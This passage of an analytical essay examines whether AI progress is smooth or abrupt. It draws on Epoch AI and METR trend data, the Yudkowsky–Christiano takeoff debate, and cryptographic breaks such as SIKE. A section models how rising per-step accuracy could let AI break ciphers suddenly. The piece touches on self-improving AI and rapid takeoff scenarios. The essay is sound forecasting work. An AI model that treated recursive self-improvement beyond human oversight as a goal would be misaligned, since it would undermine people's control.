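Reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning is probably the best example of one idea that raised aggregate capability. The best score on Epoch AI's index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. METR measures the length of tasks models can complete by how long the same tasks take skilled people. *METR Time Horizons* describes an update in which the doubling time of that length fell from seven months to about three and a half.

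So a technique with very broad effects roughly doubled the rate of progress but didn't make capability leap to a new level. But one of the four measures in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, based on a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), observes that progress in OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024 and in Anthropic's only in late 2025, and suspects that the same technique caused both changes.

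### The argument over abrupt progress

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long argued that AI could improve very abruptly. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) he pointed to human evolution. Our brains are only a few times larger than a chimpanzee's and have much the same design, yet only humans build rockets. A modest improvement in the underlying machinery might therefore enormously increase what it can do. He also expected AI systems to improve their own design, with each improvement making the next one easier.

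AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* collects arguments like these and finds none of them convincing. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) It argues that natural selection wasn't selecting for skills like rocket science, and that if it had been, it might have produced apes that were slightly worse engineers than we are. On self-improvement, it argues that feedback loops are common but very few run fast enough to dominate everything else.

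Cryptography bears most directly on what AI Impacts calls the "one algorithm" argument, which is that if intelligence rests on one simple idea, whoever finds it may gain nearly everything at once. AI Impacts replies that jumps are rare even though people have invented many simple things. It would change its mind if someone showed that intelligence is unusually simple and that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps. Broken codes support the second condition a little, since combining a 1997 theorem with SIKE's public keys was a compact idea with a huge effect, but they don't show whether intelligence is unusually simple.

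*Takeoff speeds* (2018), by Paul Christiano, who once led language model alignment research at OpenAI, is the best-known case for continuous AI progress. Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of almost anything is easier to build. He concluded that if many people are trying to build powerful AI, someone will build a slightly less powerful one first, and the world will already have changed when the better one arrives. He still expected progress to be extremely fast. He also asked those who expect a jump for their best historical examples.

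SIKE is a good candidate for a sudden jump, because nobody published intermediate attacks, such as one that took 100 bits of work and then one that took 70, before Castryck and Decru broke it. Christiano could reply that few people were attacking SIKE, whereas the competition to build AI is intense, and that his argument concerns broad usefulness rather than a single problem. This reply is fairly convincing for SIKE, but Joux's attack is harder to dismiss because other specialists were competing to set the same records.

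Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed in 2021 and 2022 about how likely an AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky's forecast, but it is weak evidence about jumps, because steady progress, if faster than Christiano expected, would have led to the same score.

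Yudkowsky responded to OpenAI's loss figures in November 2026 by saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. A smooth curve is therefore weak grounds for reassurance, because aggregate progress can be easy to extrapolate even when a particular ability, such as breaking a cipher, is a surprise.

### Sudden breaks from steady progress

One of AI Impacts' ten large jumps, in the speed of crossing the Atlantic, came from an aeroplane even though aeroplanes were improving steadily. Grace explains that the Wright brothers' first machine flew at about 30 miles an hour in 1903, which would have put it only about six years ahead of the trend for ships if it could have crossed the Atlantic. But no aeroplane had the range to cross non-stop until 1919. By then aeroplanes were about four times as fast as the best liners, so the first non-stop crossing added sixteen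 years of steady improvement to the record at once.

AI can break codes in the same way. Suppose an attack takes 20 reasoning steps, all of which must be right, and a model has the same probability of getting each one right. Suppose also that somebody runs the model 100 times and tests every result. The table assumes that errors are independent.

| Chance of getting each step right | One attempt succeeds | At least one of 100 succeeds |
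|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.004% | 0.4% |
| 70% | 0.08% | 8% |
| 80% | 1.2% | 69% |
| 90% | 12% | over 99.9% |

As the model's accuracy on each step rises from 60% to 90%, the scheme goes from almost certainly safe to almost certainly broken. The change is this sharp because a computer can quickly check whether an attack recovers the key, so one success among many failures is enough. Neither the model nor AI as a whole has to improve suddenly for this to happen. If different schemes require different levels of accuracy, they will be broken one after another, and the total number broken could rise quite smoothly.

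The AI attacks of 2026 are consistent with this. HAWK was broken suddenly, but the five models that Fluri and colleagues tested show no large gap between one model and the next in the share of full-strength schemes they broke. A dramatic break found by AI is therefore weak evidence that overall AI capability has just jumped. Likewise, smooth improvement in overall capability is no reason to expect that any particular cipher will fail gradually.

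Many problems may need about the same level of ability, so steady progress could solve many of them in a short time. Pachocki believes pretraining could be next, and overfeed.news quotes him suggesting that an avalanche of fundamental advances there, like the recent one in mathematics, is conceivable as soon as 2027. Pretraining research may be only one task in a hundred, but better pretraining would help with the other 99. AI could then supply both the unused improvements of the second premise and the broad effect of the third.

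Testing those improvements would slow the process down. Anyone with a laptop could check the attack on SIKE in an hour, but the largest training runs take three or four months, according to the outside estimates that gw cites, and only a few companies can afford them. Small experiments are much quicker, but ideas that work on small models don't always work on large ones. Even if AI found a hundred good ideas in a week, they wouldn't have their full effect until the next big training run, and users would then receive all of them in one release.
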